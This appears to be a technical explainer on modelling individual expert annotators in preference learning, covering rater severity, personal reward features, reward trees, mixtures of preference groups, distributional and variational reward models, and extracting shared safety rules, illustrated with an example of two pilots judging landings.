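A single severity number also can't represent a pilot who judges jolts harshly and distance leniently. Sachdeva and Boudol add a term for each combination of rater and question. In their study, these terms show where language models judge particular aspects of hate speech differently from people. Severity may also change over months of annotation, and *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* allows for that.

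None of this works on pairwise judgments alone, because they don't record strictness. To measure strictness, an engineer has to ask another question, such as whether the pilot would accept each landing.

### Personal weights on shared features

Comparisons can still show what each annotator cares about. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each annotator a separate reward function built from shared parts:

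reward for annotator h = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

A neural network computes the same features of an option for every annotator, but each annotator h has their own weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Training adjusts the features and everyone's weights together until the Bradley–Terry model fits the comparisons. Besides the comparisons, training requires only a code number for each annotator. Nobody has to name the features, so the method suits experts with tacit knowledge. For a new annotator, the engineer freezes the features and fits only the new weights, which a few dozen comparisons can be enough to do.

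Barreto and colleagues tested this on about 61,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They simulated annotators who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated annotators, the model predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Another version, which learned its features from pooled data and fitted personal weights only afterward, did no better than a model with no personal weights.

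A more realistic test used eight existing reward models as the annotators on one data set and ten on another. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The reward models were trained on data from real people, but each represented an average of many people, so neither test shows how well the method would recover one surgeon's or one pilot's preferences.

The fitted features may not correspond to anything an expert would recognize. For example, pilot A's reward might be 3 × smoothness + 1 × margin, where margin is the runway left over, and pilot B's might be 1 × smoothness + 3 × margin. If we define P = smoothness + margin and Q = smoothness − margin, A's reward becomes 2P + Q and B's becomes 2P − Q. In the first description, the pilots weight comfort and safety differently. In the second, they value P equally and have opposite preferences about Q. Both descriptions predict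 exactly the same judgments, so the comparisons cannot be used to determine which is better.

Barreto and colleagues note that engineers can add hand-designed features for agreed measures such as safety. If margin were a fixed feature, the weights would be easier to interpret. A small weight on margin could still mean either that A thinks the risk is low or that A is willing to accept more risk.

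### Explanations as a signature

Annotators can also differ consistently in how they explain their judgments. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and wrote a reason each time. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which annotator wrote each answer, then tested it on sentence pairs it had not seen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

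The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when given one answer and its explanation, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers averaged 50 answers by the same person. A single explanation is mostly about the sentences in question, and averaging over many items cancels that content and leaves the person's habits.

Those habits include differences in both judgment and style. One annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others, which is a difference in judgment. Another wrote the longest explanations, but an engineer learns nothing about the sentences from the length of an explanation. A classifier could probably recognize pilot B by a preference for short sentences as easily as by a concern about stopping distance. The study, which used four annotators on a task requiring no expertise, is good evidence that differences between annotators can be stable, but a stable difference is not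 necessarily important.

Chen and colleagues then trained language models to imitate a chosen annotator. Their method pairs that annotator's explanation of an item with another person's and trains the model to favor the first, while treating the second as valid too. On the sentence task, they mostly paired explanations supporting the same verdict, so the model had to learn from differences in reasoning or wording. An engineer could use such a model to guess what a pilot might say about a new landing, but would still need to ask the pilot.

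### Reward trees for fast jets

A neural network's features are hard to inspect. Bewley and Lecue, in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, introduced reward trees as a readable alternative, and Bewley and colleagues developed the method for fast jets. A tree's rules sort the moments of a flight into groups, called leaves, that each have their own reward. Fitting a tree takes four steps:

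1. **Score whole flights.** The Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into one score per flight, without looking at any measurements.
2. **Share the scores among the leaves.** The method divides each flight's score by the flight's length, then averages the results over all the moments in a leaf. Say a leaf contains four seconds from a flight worth −0.5 per second, two from a flight worth −1 and four from a flight worth −2. Its reward is (−2 − 2 − 8) / 10 = −1.2.
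3. **Grow the tree.** Starting from a single leaf, the computer tries every possible new rule and keeps the one that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. It stops when no rule helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
4. **Prune it.** The computer removes rules one by one and chooses the version with the best balance between few errors and few leaves.

Bewley and Lecue's original version chose rules in step 3 by how similar they made the scores within each leaf. Choosing them by the number of wrong predictions worked better on all three tasks that Bewley and colleagues tried.

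The judges in those tasks were the formulas that stood in for pilots, and in the main experiments their judgments contained no errors. The researchers collected 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights and repeated the whole process ten times. The figures in the table are medians. A 0 means the trained agent did as well as an agent with direct access to the judge's formula, a 1 means it did no better than random actions, and a negative number means it beat the agent with direct access.

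| Task | What the judge wanted | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow: join the path of a jet flying straight | A short distance to the jet, with matching orientation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase: pursue a jet flying erratically | A distance of 20, the jet in view, wings level, altitude above 50 | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land: approach a runway | Steady descent, good alignment, gentle control | 0.014 | 0.050 |

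Trees therefore reduce performance slightly, but an engineer can read them. The best Chase tree had 17 leaves and contained the judge's safety rule, giving a low reward for any moment below an altitude of 50. The agent trained on it broke that limit in 8 of 500 flights. Bewley and colleagues could also trace the rule back to 49 comparisons between flights that had entered the leaf for altitudes below 50 and flights that had entered the leaf next to it. The judge had preferred the higher flight every time.

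The tree did not recover the judge's ideal distance of 20. The lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. So a pilot may care about something even if their tree has no rule about it. The altitude rule was easy to find because the judge's formula imposed an enormous penalty below 50, and real pilots may not have such sharp limits.

The method still worked when judges made random errors on up to about 20% of comparisons, well above the 12.8% that expert users made in the interface study. But these judges were simulated by a formula with random errors, so the test did not cover differences of opinion between experts. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that real projects would involve several experts with different knowledge. They propose fitting one tree to each expert and comparing the trees to find biases, inconsistencies and trade-offs, which could also help to assess and train the experts.

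### Two trees for two pilots

For the landing example, the comparison might look like this. The rewards are invented, and the measurements include the runway that would remain after the aircraft stops.

| Runway left | Pilot A's tree | Pilot B's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 m | −5 | −5 |
| 100 to 300 m | 0 if smooth, −1 if firm | −5 |
| Over 300 m | 0 if smooth, −1 if firm | 0 |

A single pooled reward would have combined the two pilots' preferences into a mild preference for smoothness and a mild dislike of long landings. The separate trees show that both pilots object to using up the runway, A when less than 100 meters remain and B when less than 300 remain. When more than 300 meters remain, they differ only about smoothness, which is probably a matter of style. The landings that need investigating are those that leave between 100 and 300 meters, far fewer than all the landings on which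 A and B disagree.

The engineer has to check that the two thresholds reflect the pilots' actual limits, because the method places each threshold halfway between two values that occur in the recordings. If A saw landings that left 50 meters and 150 meters but nothing in between, A's tree would set the threshold at 100 meters even if A's own limit were 60. Both pilots should therefore judge the same recordings, including many near the disputed values. Refitting each tree to random subsets of the comparisons would show how far its threshold moves by chance.

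The sizes of the rewards are less informative than the thresholds. Bewley and colleagues rescale every set of flight scores to a standard spread, so a pilot with strong feelings and a pilot with weak ones can end up with similar numbers. A −5 in A's tree may not mean the same degree of alarm as a −5 in B's.

No published study appears to have done this with real pilots. The nearest work is probably *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a small drone to fly loops. One person compared 1,000 pairs of simulated flights in under five hours, and the resulting controller flew the loops on a real drone. The reward model was a group of neural networks, not a tree, and the researchers left studying several annotators for future work.

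In Merk and colleagues' study, the annotator had also written the reward formula for the same maneuver, yet the formula agreed with the annotator's own choices only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties. They attribute the gap to qualities such as smoothness and timing that are hard to put into a formula. They do not report asking the annotator the same questions twice, so part of the gap may come from inconsistent answers. Either way, recovering the preferences of a synthetic judge, such as this formula, is an easier test for a method than recovering a person's.

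### Stable differences and danger

All of these models predict an answer from the annotator and the options, so expected harm can influence them only through the annotators' answers. Landings that leave 200 meters of runway might end in an overrun once in 10,000 times, or once in a billion. If neither A nor B has ever had an overrun, they may hold the same views and give the same answers in either case, and the fitted accuracies, severities, weights and trees would then be the same too.

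Expected harm is therefore not identifiable from these data, meaning that no number of judgments would determine it, even if we knew who made each one. Recording annotators' identities can show that A and B differ, that the difference persists when they are asked again, and roughly where it lies. Determining expected harm would require finding out what happens to aircraft that stop with 200 meters of runway left.

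### Few experts, little overlap and privacy

Expert annotators are scarce, and more answers from the same few people cannot fully make up for that. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's average error on its training data can be from its average error on the whole population of annotators. With m annotators and unlimited comparisons from each, the limit is

(g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × V)) / 3m

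where V is the variance of the average error between annotators and g depends on how sure the engineer wants to be (3.69 for 95%). On an error scale from 0 to 1 and with V = 0.04, five annotators give a limit of 0.59, which guarantees almost nothing, and 500 give 0.03. The actual gap may be much smaller than the limit. The problem also matters less to an engineer who only wants to model the five pilots in the room than to one who wants to know what pilots in general would say.

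By the same mathematics, a fixed budget is best spent asking as many people as possible one question each. But nobody then answers the same question twice, so a stable difference between annotators can't be told apart from inconsistency. A project with ten surgeons has little choice but to ask each of them many questions, so it might as well repeat some.

Rare hazards make the shortage worse. If 1% of 500 recordings are hazardous, a pilot sees five hazards. A pilot who misses one of the five has an estimated miss rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 72%.

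Annotators must also judge some of the same cases. If D passes 90% of one set of landings and B passes 60% of another, B may be stricter or may have seen worse landings. The hate-speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol use contain 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 annotators, and most comments got only a few ratings. A reference set of 70 comments, each rated more than 200 times, was the basis for a common scale. In medical training, *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* uses simulation to study a method that compares examiners at different centers by video. An airline could similarly give every pilot a shared set of recordings to judge, including some of the disputed ones.

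Finally, recording who made each judgment can harm the annotators. Code numbers give limited protection when an airline has four annotators and one of them is known to fly from short runways. Written reasons make annotators even easier to identify. Chen and colleagues' classifier, trained on other samples of four people's writing, told them apart almost perfectly from 50 answers each. A pilot whose tree shows a tolerance for short margins might reasonably fear retraining or discipline, especially if managers adopt the idea of using trees to assess experts.

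Pilots who expect that may give the answers in the manual instead of their own, and the data would show agreement where the pilots actually disagree. The engineer could ask someone outside the airline to keep the list that links codes to names. That person could pass follow-up questions about the 95 landings to pilot B without telling the engineer or the airline who B is.

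## Modeling experts as a mixture of groups

Modeling each pilot separately requires many answers from every pilot. If pilots fall into a few groups, such as those who learned on short runways and those who learned on long ones, an engineer can combine the answers within each group and ask each pilot fewer questions. When nobody knows in advance which pilots belong to which group, the engineer can fit a mixture of preferences to look for the groups in the pilots' judgments.

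### Fitting the groups

In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each group has its own reward function and makes up some share of the annotators. With two groups, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers option 1 to option 2 is

P(1 preferred) = share of group 1 × P(1 preferred in group 1) + share of group 2 × P(1 preferred in group 2)

Engineers usually fit the groups by expectation–maximization (EM), the back-and-forth procedure that Dawid and Skene used for error rates:

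1. Choose the number of groups and give each one a rough starting reward.
2. For each annotator and each group, multiply the group's share by the probability of all that annotator's answers under the group's reward. Rescale the results so that they add up to one. They are the annotator's membership probabilities.
3. Refit each group's reward to everyone's answers, weighting each annotator by their probability of belonging to that group. Set each group's share to the average membership probability.
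4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose two groups are equally large, one favoring smooth landings by 2 and the other opposing them by 2. A pilot judges three similar pairs and picks the smooth landing in two of them. Step 2 compares 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.093, with 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.013, so the pilot belongs to the first group with probability 0.88. Picking the smooth landing all three times would have raised this probability to 0.998.

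*The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a simpler version that assigns each person to a single group and stops when nobody changes groups. A pilot who fits both groups almost equally well still counts as a full member of one.

EM may also settle on the wrong groups. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) describes a way to train systems on preferences from several groups and proves that its version of EM converges, but only to a point where small changes no longer improve the fit. A different starting point might lead to better groups, so the engineer should try several. EM will also return three groups whenever the engineer asks for three, whether or not the pilots divide that way.

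### Why one vote from each pilot is not enough

The pooled vote of the two groups above splits 50/50 between a smooth and a firm landing, as it would if every pilot were indifferent.

Asking each pilot about a second, similar pair separates these cases. A pilot who favors the smooth landing picks it both times with probability 0.776, and a pilot who opposes it does so with probability 0.014. For an equal mix of the two, the average is 0.395. Indifferent pilots would pick the smooth landing twice with probability 0.25.

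Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add that some pilots who see no difference or cannot judge may pick at random only because the form makes them choose.

| What the pilots are like | Vote for the smooth landing | Same pilot picks it twice | "No difference" answers, if the form allows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting preference, but lean one way each time | 50% | 0.25 | None |
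| Half favor it by 2, half oppose it by 2 | 50% | 0.395 | None |
| See no difference, but have to choose | 50% | 0.25 | All |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous either-or votes determine only the average preference. Repeated answers measure how much of the split between experts lasts, and a "no difference" option measures how often the form forced them to choose. An engineer needs both measurements to tell the three rows apart.

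Two different pilots disagree 50% of the time, while one pilot contradicts their own earlier answer 21% of the time. The gap of 0.29 reflects lasting differences between pilots and would be zero without them. It equals half the variance of the pilots' tendencies, on a scale from −1 (always firm) to 1 (always smooth).

Twenty pilots might be enough to notice such a split. The chance that 15 or more would give the same answer twice is about 2% if the pilots have no lasting preferences and about 77% if they fall into the two groups. The calculation assumes that pilots do not rely on memory of their first answer when giving the second, which is a reason to use similar pairs instead of identical ones. The pairs must still match in everything that matters to safety, or a justified different answer will look like inconsistency.

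Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for acting on these measurements. The engineer averages out the disagreement if there is little lasting split and few people are undecided, personalizes the system if the split is large, and asks for more information if many are undecided. In their simulations, the rule reliably led to the right action only when people answered repeatedly and had a "no difference" option. The rule does not suit every split between experts. If pilots disagree about the danger of a wet runway, someone should investigate that danger before building an agent for each side.

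### Recovering groups from many options

Anonymous votes are more informative when pilots compare many landings. Suppose half the pilots give three landings scores of 4, 2 and 0, while the other half are indifferent. The best landing gets 69% of the votes against the middle one, and the middle one gets 69% against the worst. From those two results, a single Bradley–Terry model would predict that the best landing gets 83% against the worst, but the true figure is 74%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, so mismatches like this one are a clue that groups exist.

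Several papers examine when a mixture is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine the groups uniquely. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studies complete rankings. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by assuming that an annotator picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. The paper proves that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options. Two groups therefore require at least four options, and four are enough.

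With more options, a weaker guarantee called generic identifiability covers many more groups. It allows some mixtures to be unidentifiable, but randomly chosen scores must have zero probability of producing one. It holds for up to 2 groups with six options, 6 with eight and 24 with ten.

These limits matter when researchers name the groups. Another team fitted four voting blocs to Irish ballots that ranked five candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that four groups are not identifiable from five options, so a different set of blocs might fit the ballots equally well.

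Experts don't always have to rank every option. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) showed that two groups are identifiable from each annotator's top three options, from rankings of four options at a time, or from a combination of top-two lists and pairwise judgments. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that two Bradley–Terry groups are generically identifiable from anonymous pairwise judgments alone if there are at least five options.

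One of the exceptions matters for safety. Suppose pilots compare a long landing, a fast landing and several ordinary ones that everybody scores at 0.

| | Long landing | Fast landing |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1, half the pilots | 2 | 2 |
| Airline 1, the other half | −2 | −2 |
| Airline 2, half the pilots | 2 | −2 |
| Airline 2, the other half | −2 | 2 |

At one airline, half the pilots are more cautious than the rest about everything, while at another, the pilots disagree about which landing is worse. Every pair of landings gets a 50/50 vote at both airlines, so a researcher couldn't tell the airlines apart from any number of anonymous votes. Asking each pilot about both landings would quickly reveal the difference.

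An exact mirror image like this is unlikely, but a near one is also a problem because real data are limited. If the groups that favor and oppose the smooth landing made up 52% and 48% of the pilots, the smooth landing would win 51.5% of the votes. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 4,000 votes. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a similar concern about training systems directly on either-or votes, and a proposal to collect three-way feedback instead.

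### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooling is still common. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley–Terry formula, and one of them beat all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks. Pooling can evidently capture preferences that many people share, but benchmark scores are less useful for predicting how it affects an unusual preference.

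Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when there is hidden context, a pooled model ranks options by Borda count, given unlimited data and every pair compared equally often. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's inputs, such as an annotator's group or a weather report that only some pilots have read. An option's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives.

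A Borda count depends much more on how many experts prefer an option than on how much is at stake for each. Suppose nine experts value an option 0.2 higher than the alternative and a tenth values it 10 lower, perhaps because only the tenth knows that it can kill somebody. The average difference is (9 × 0.2 − 10) / 10, or −0.82, which favors the alternative. But if all ten always pick what they prefer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues assume, the dangerous option wins the vote 9 to 1.

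With Bradley–Terry errors, the result is less lopsided. The nine experts pick the option only 55% of the time, so its share of the votes falls to 49.5%, and the pooled model scores it only 0.02 below the alternative. If the nine favored it by 0.3 instead, it would win at least 51.7% of the votes however strongly the tenth objected, because that expert casts only a tenth of the votes.

The average also has a weakness, because it assumes a score of 10 means the same thing for every expert. In a Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 10 means only that the expert would make the opposite choice about once in 22,000 comparisons. A pilot who always picks the smoother landing out of habit can have a score as extreme as one who always avoids a crash. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context. They also warn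 that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Pooling ranks options by average value if the hidden differences vary independently and in the same way for every option. Careless mistakes may roughly meet this condition, but a hazard that only some experts know about does not, because it lowers those experts' scores for particular options.

How often each option appears in the data can also change which one wins. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the annotators score three options at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them at 3, 9 and 4. Option 2 has the highest average. But if options 1 and 2 are equally common and option 3's share of the data rises from 2% to 4%, a method that pools all the annotators switches from preferring option 2 to preferring option 1. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct this.

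Another of their examples resembles the compromise between the two pilots. A third of people strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but the pooled method ranks them first.

If one group supplies enough of the data, the pooled ranking can be identical to that group's own. Lin and Brown derive a threshold for how much is enough. Suppose there are ten recordings, and whenever the groups disagree about a pair, the largest group places at least four other recordings between the two. The pooled ranking then matches the largest group's if that group supplies more than 9/14 (about 64%) of the judgments.

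Experts who know how their preferences are pooled may also have a reason to misreport them, as voters do under the Borda rule. Pilot B could mark down every smooth landing, even the harmless ones, to make sure the long ones lose.

### Giving each option a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible values instead of one score. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation (SD), and the chance of preferring option 1 is

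P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((mean of 1 − mean of 2) / √(SD of 1² + SD of 2²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Training adjusts the means and SDs to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The other version spreads the probability over a fixed set of values, so it can represent two separate camps.

Suppose a long landing has a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 3, and a firm one has a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.5. The long landing wins 57% of comparisons, and an agent that maximizes the mean would choose it. A risk-averse agent could instead compare the first percentiles, the values that each landing falls below 1% of the time. The first percentile is −6.5 for the long landing and −1.2 for the firm one, so this agent would choose the firm one.

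The researchers tested the method on a data set for training chatbots. People had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's inputs didn't include which criterion they had used. In the bell-curve version, the share of variation in value that the recorded inputs explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data indicated that the inputs were missing information that affected people's choices.

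They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
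| Fixed set of values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of values, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the first percentile nearly halved the error rate relative to the ordinary model but slightly reduced helpfulness. Without that step, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one.

The approach worked here because the answers with a wide range of values were the harmful ones. Pilots could easily produce the opposite pattern. If half of them strongly dislike firm landings, those landings get the wide range, and a risk-averse agent avoids them even though they are safer. The range also includes ordinary inconsistency, since the method doesn't use annotators' identities and treats random errors as hidden context.

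Zhang and colleagues, who sorted the causes of disagreement over chatbot answers, also trained a distributional model. It scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models on a measure of how well a model separates disputed pairs of answers from agreed ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard models scored slightly below chance, so the distributional model still makes many mistakes.

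### Inferring each person's hidden context

A range of values describes a population but can't predict what a particular pilot will prefer. Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, estimates each person's hidden context from several of their answers:

1. A neural network called the encoder reads a batch of one annotator's judgments. It outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that stands for whatever distinguishes this person's preferences.
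2. The reward model takes an option together with a value of z drawn from that distribution, and outputs a score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such scores into a predicted choice.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the annotator's actual choices more probable. It also penalizes the encoder for moving the distribution of z far from a standard starting distribution.

The engineer only needs to know one thing about the annotators, which is who gave which answers. People with similar preferences tend to get similar values of z, so groups can show up as clusters without anyone choosing the number of groups.

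Poddar and colleagues found that the size of the fitted rewards varied widely between values of z, so they replaced an option's raw score with the average probability that the annotator would prefer it to other options in the data. This puts each annotator's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and it improved training. But the new score is a Borda count for one person, and it discards most of the difference between an option that a pilot mildly dislikes and one that the pilot thinks would cause a crash.

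The method did well in tests with simulated annotators. The table shows how often reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model, correctly predicted an annotator's choice.

| Simulated annotators | Pooled | Distributional | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who rank pets differently, disputed pairs only | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two who value either helpfulness or honesty | 50% | 50% | 75% |
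| Four who each value a different quality | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The last two data sets left out pairs that everyone agreed on, which makes pooling look worse than it would on ordinary data. Even so, accuracy fell from 75% to 61% as the number of annotators rose from two to four. In simulated navigation, choosing the most informative questions achieved the same performance with half as many answers, which would help when annotators, such as surgeons, have little time.

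Researchers have since extended the idea. In 2025, Barreto and colleagues did something similar without an encoder by giving each person their own weights on shared features. In 2026, Lin and Brown adapted the encoder to extract what the groups have in common. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, others use EM to infer people's types and train a separate system for each type.

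Shirali and colleagues looked for a way to train one system for everybody without modeling individuals. A second answer from the same person makes it possible to partly correct the error from pooling. If every group judges every pair, a fully correct method exists, but it can learn only from the pairs on which all the groups agree. They prove that no such direct method can learn from the other pairs, and conclude that achieving both accuracy and efficiency requires training individual reward models.

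Most of this work aims to give each user what they prefer. That makes sense for a chatbot's tone, but an agent that faithfully learns pilot A's preferences does not help a passenger landing on a short, wet runway. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that a single policy may be better where safety matters more than individual preferences.

### Clusters come without labels

Suppose EM divides the pilots into one group that favors smooth, long landings by 2 and another that opposes them by 2. The groups could differ only in taste, or one could have noticed a danger that the other has missed, and the fitted numbers would be the same in both cases. The numbering of the groups is arbitrary, and the engineer chooses names such as "cautious" and "relaxed". If one group consists of pilots from short runways, that is a useful hint that the disagreement is about risk, but pilots at the same airport may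 also share habits they learned from the same instructor.

A mixture also puts each expert in the same group for all questions, but a pilot might agree with one set of colleagues about comfort and another about stopping distance. Two independent splits would require four groups, each with fewer pilots. A latent variable with several dimensions can represent these splits better, though its dimensions, like the groups, are unlabeled.

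A mixture model may not form a separate group for a hazard that only one expert has seen. Suppose ten pilots each judge 100 pairs. In 95 pairs, the pilots disagree about smoothness, with five scoring 2 and five scoring −2. The remaining five pairs involve a hazard that only pilot B recognizes, so B scores −2 where the other nine score 2.

Dividing the pilots by taste reduces the total loss, which fitting minimizes, by about 310 on average. Separating B from everyone else reduces it by only about 40, and most of that comes from fitting B's taste. With two groups, EM will therefore divide the pilots by taste and put B with four colleagues who don't see the hazard.

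Adding a third group for B would reduce the loss by a further 5.5 or so. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for choosing the number of groups, each new parameter must reduce the loss by about 3.5 when there are 1,000 answers. A third group needs at least three parameters (its share, its taste and its view of the hazard), so it would have to reduce the loss by more than 10, and it fails the rule. If the clustering never finds B's view, methods that train for the worst-off group can't protect it either.

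Besides fitting groups, the engineer could look for pairs where one pilot repeatedly departs from what their group predicts, and ask that pilot about them again. Collecting more pairs about the hazard would also help. With 50 instead of five, adding the third group would reduce the loss by about 55 and easily pass the test. But the engineer would already have to suspect the hazard to collect those pairs.

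## Treating safety as what all experts share

A mixture of preferences describes how groups of pilots differ, and it can miss a hazard that only one pilot has noticed. An engineer could instead look for what the pilots have in common. They want different things from a landing, but presumably none of them wants to run off the runway. If other experts are like this, safety is whatever they all share, and the rest is style. An engineer could then extract the safety rules from their judgments without anybody writing the rules down.

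### A personal part and a shared part

Lin and Brown turn this idea into a formula. They assume that an annotator's reward for each step of a recording has two parts:

reward for annotator h = personal reward for h + shared reward

The personal part covers the annotator's own goals, such as speed or comfort. The shared part is −K if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise, where K is a large penalty. All annotators agree on which steps are unsafe and on the size of K.

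If the penalty K for an unsafe step is large enough, no annotator will accept an unsafe step for a personal goal. Suppose each recording lasts 20 steps and personal rewards range from −1 to 1. The least appealing safe recording scores −20, and the most appealing recording with one unsafe step scores 20 − K, so every annotator prefers the safe one if K is above 40. In general, any K greater than twice the number of steps times the largest personal reward is enough. Lin and Brown prove that all annotators then rank every pair of one safe and one unsafe recording the same way. A single pooled reward model will also score every safe recording above every unsafe one if it is given unlimited judgments without errors.

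By the same arithmetic, experts can disagree only over recordings with equal numbers of unsafe steps. Every annotator subtracts another K for each extra unsafe step, so they all prefer whichever recording has fewer. Under these assumptions every disagreement is stylistic, and an engineer who accepted the assumptions would have to treat the dispute between pilots A and B over the wet runway as a matter of taste.

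### Combining skills instead of rewards

The pooled reward could supply the safety rules for a new task. An engineer who has a reward for reaching a destination quickly could add the pooled reward to it and train an agent on the sum. Lin and Brown identify two problems with this. The result depends heavily on how the engineer weights the two rewards. The pooled reward also contains the annotators' personal goals, so if most of them liked to drive slowly, the sum will favor slow driving even on a task that calls for speed.

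In the extreme case, one annotator's goals take over the pooled ranking completely, as the largest group's can in a mixture. With n recordings, this must happen if that annotator supplies more than

(n − 1) / (n + N)

of the judgments. To find N, take every pair that the annotators disagree about, count how many recordings the dominant annotator ranks between the two, and use the smallest count. If the dominant annotator ranks two disputed recordings next to each other, N is zero. The threshold is then 90% for ten recordings and 99.9% for 1,000. The theorem therefore guarantees a complete takeover only in very lopsided data, but one annotator can bias the reward long before that.

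Lin and Brown propose combining behaviors instead of rewards:

1. The encoder from variational preference learning summarizes each annotator's goals as a short list of numbers.
2. The computer trains an agent to behave well under any such list. Each list gives a different skill, meaning a way of acting that suits annotators with those goals.
3. For a new task, a second agent chooses which skill to use at each step. Its reward covers only the task and contains nothing about safety. An extra term discourages it from choosing lists that would be unusual among the annotators.

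Since all the annotators penalize unsafe steps, every skill should avoid them, and so should any combination of skills. A combination of perfect skills is safe, and for imperfect skills the expected number of violations is at most the sum of their shortfalls from their best possible scores, divided by K. If K is 10, an agent that uses five skills in turn, each falling short by 2 points, would commit at most one violation on average.

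### Results with simulated annotators

Lin and Brown tested the method in six simulated environments. In three, a ball moves to a target among hazards, along a corridor at a set speed, or in a circle between two walls. In the others, a robot shaped like an ant, a swimmer or half a cheetah moves in a set direction under a speed limit. They used formulas in place of human annotators, with two or four different goals in each environment and the same safety penalty throughout. The ant's annotators, for example, each favored one of four directions, and the new tasks covered 40 directions.

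The table gives averages over the six environments. The oracle is an agent trained with access to the true safety penalty.

| What the agent learned from | Task reward (oracle = 1) | Safety cost (task reward alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true safety penalty (oracle) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward fitted to judgments about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
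| Task reward plus the pooled reward, weighted equally | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills trained on fitted personal rewards | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills trained directly on the judgments | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Both versions of the skill method eliminated at least 97% of the safety cost and earned 7% to 8% less task reward than the oracle. Most of the remaining safety cost came from the ball among hazards, the only environment where the dangers appeared in new places each time. A fixed wall or speed limit is probably easier to learn. In the ball environment, the two versions averaged 0.4 and 0.2 violations, compared with 2.2 for task reward alone and 0.1 for the oracle.

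The skill methods also worked well when one goal accounted for ten times as many judgments as each of the others. Their average safety cost rose from 0.02 to 0.03 in one version and to 0.04 in the other. For agents trained on the sum of the two rewards, the cost, averaged over ten weights, rose from 0.35 to 0.45.

Errors in the judgments were more damaging. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the labels at random, the agents became less safe but did their tasks about as well as before, so an engineer who monitored only task performance would miss the problem. Using fewer judgments overall, or giving the encoder fewer at a time, had a similar effect. With a small batch, the encoder may learn about particular recordings instead of the annotator's goals. It can then treat a dangerous recording as one the annotator likes, when the annotator chose it only because the alternative was worse.

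Experts would struggle to supply the 80,000 judgments that the main experiments used for each goal. At the pace of the person who compared drone flights for Merk and colleagues, that would take almost 400 hours. The simulated annotators also all judged the same recordings. When they judged different ones, the cost for skills trained directly on the judgments rose from 0.02 to 0.10, while the cost for the other version hardly changed.

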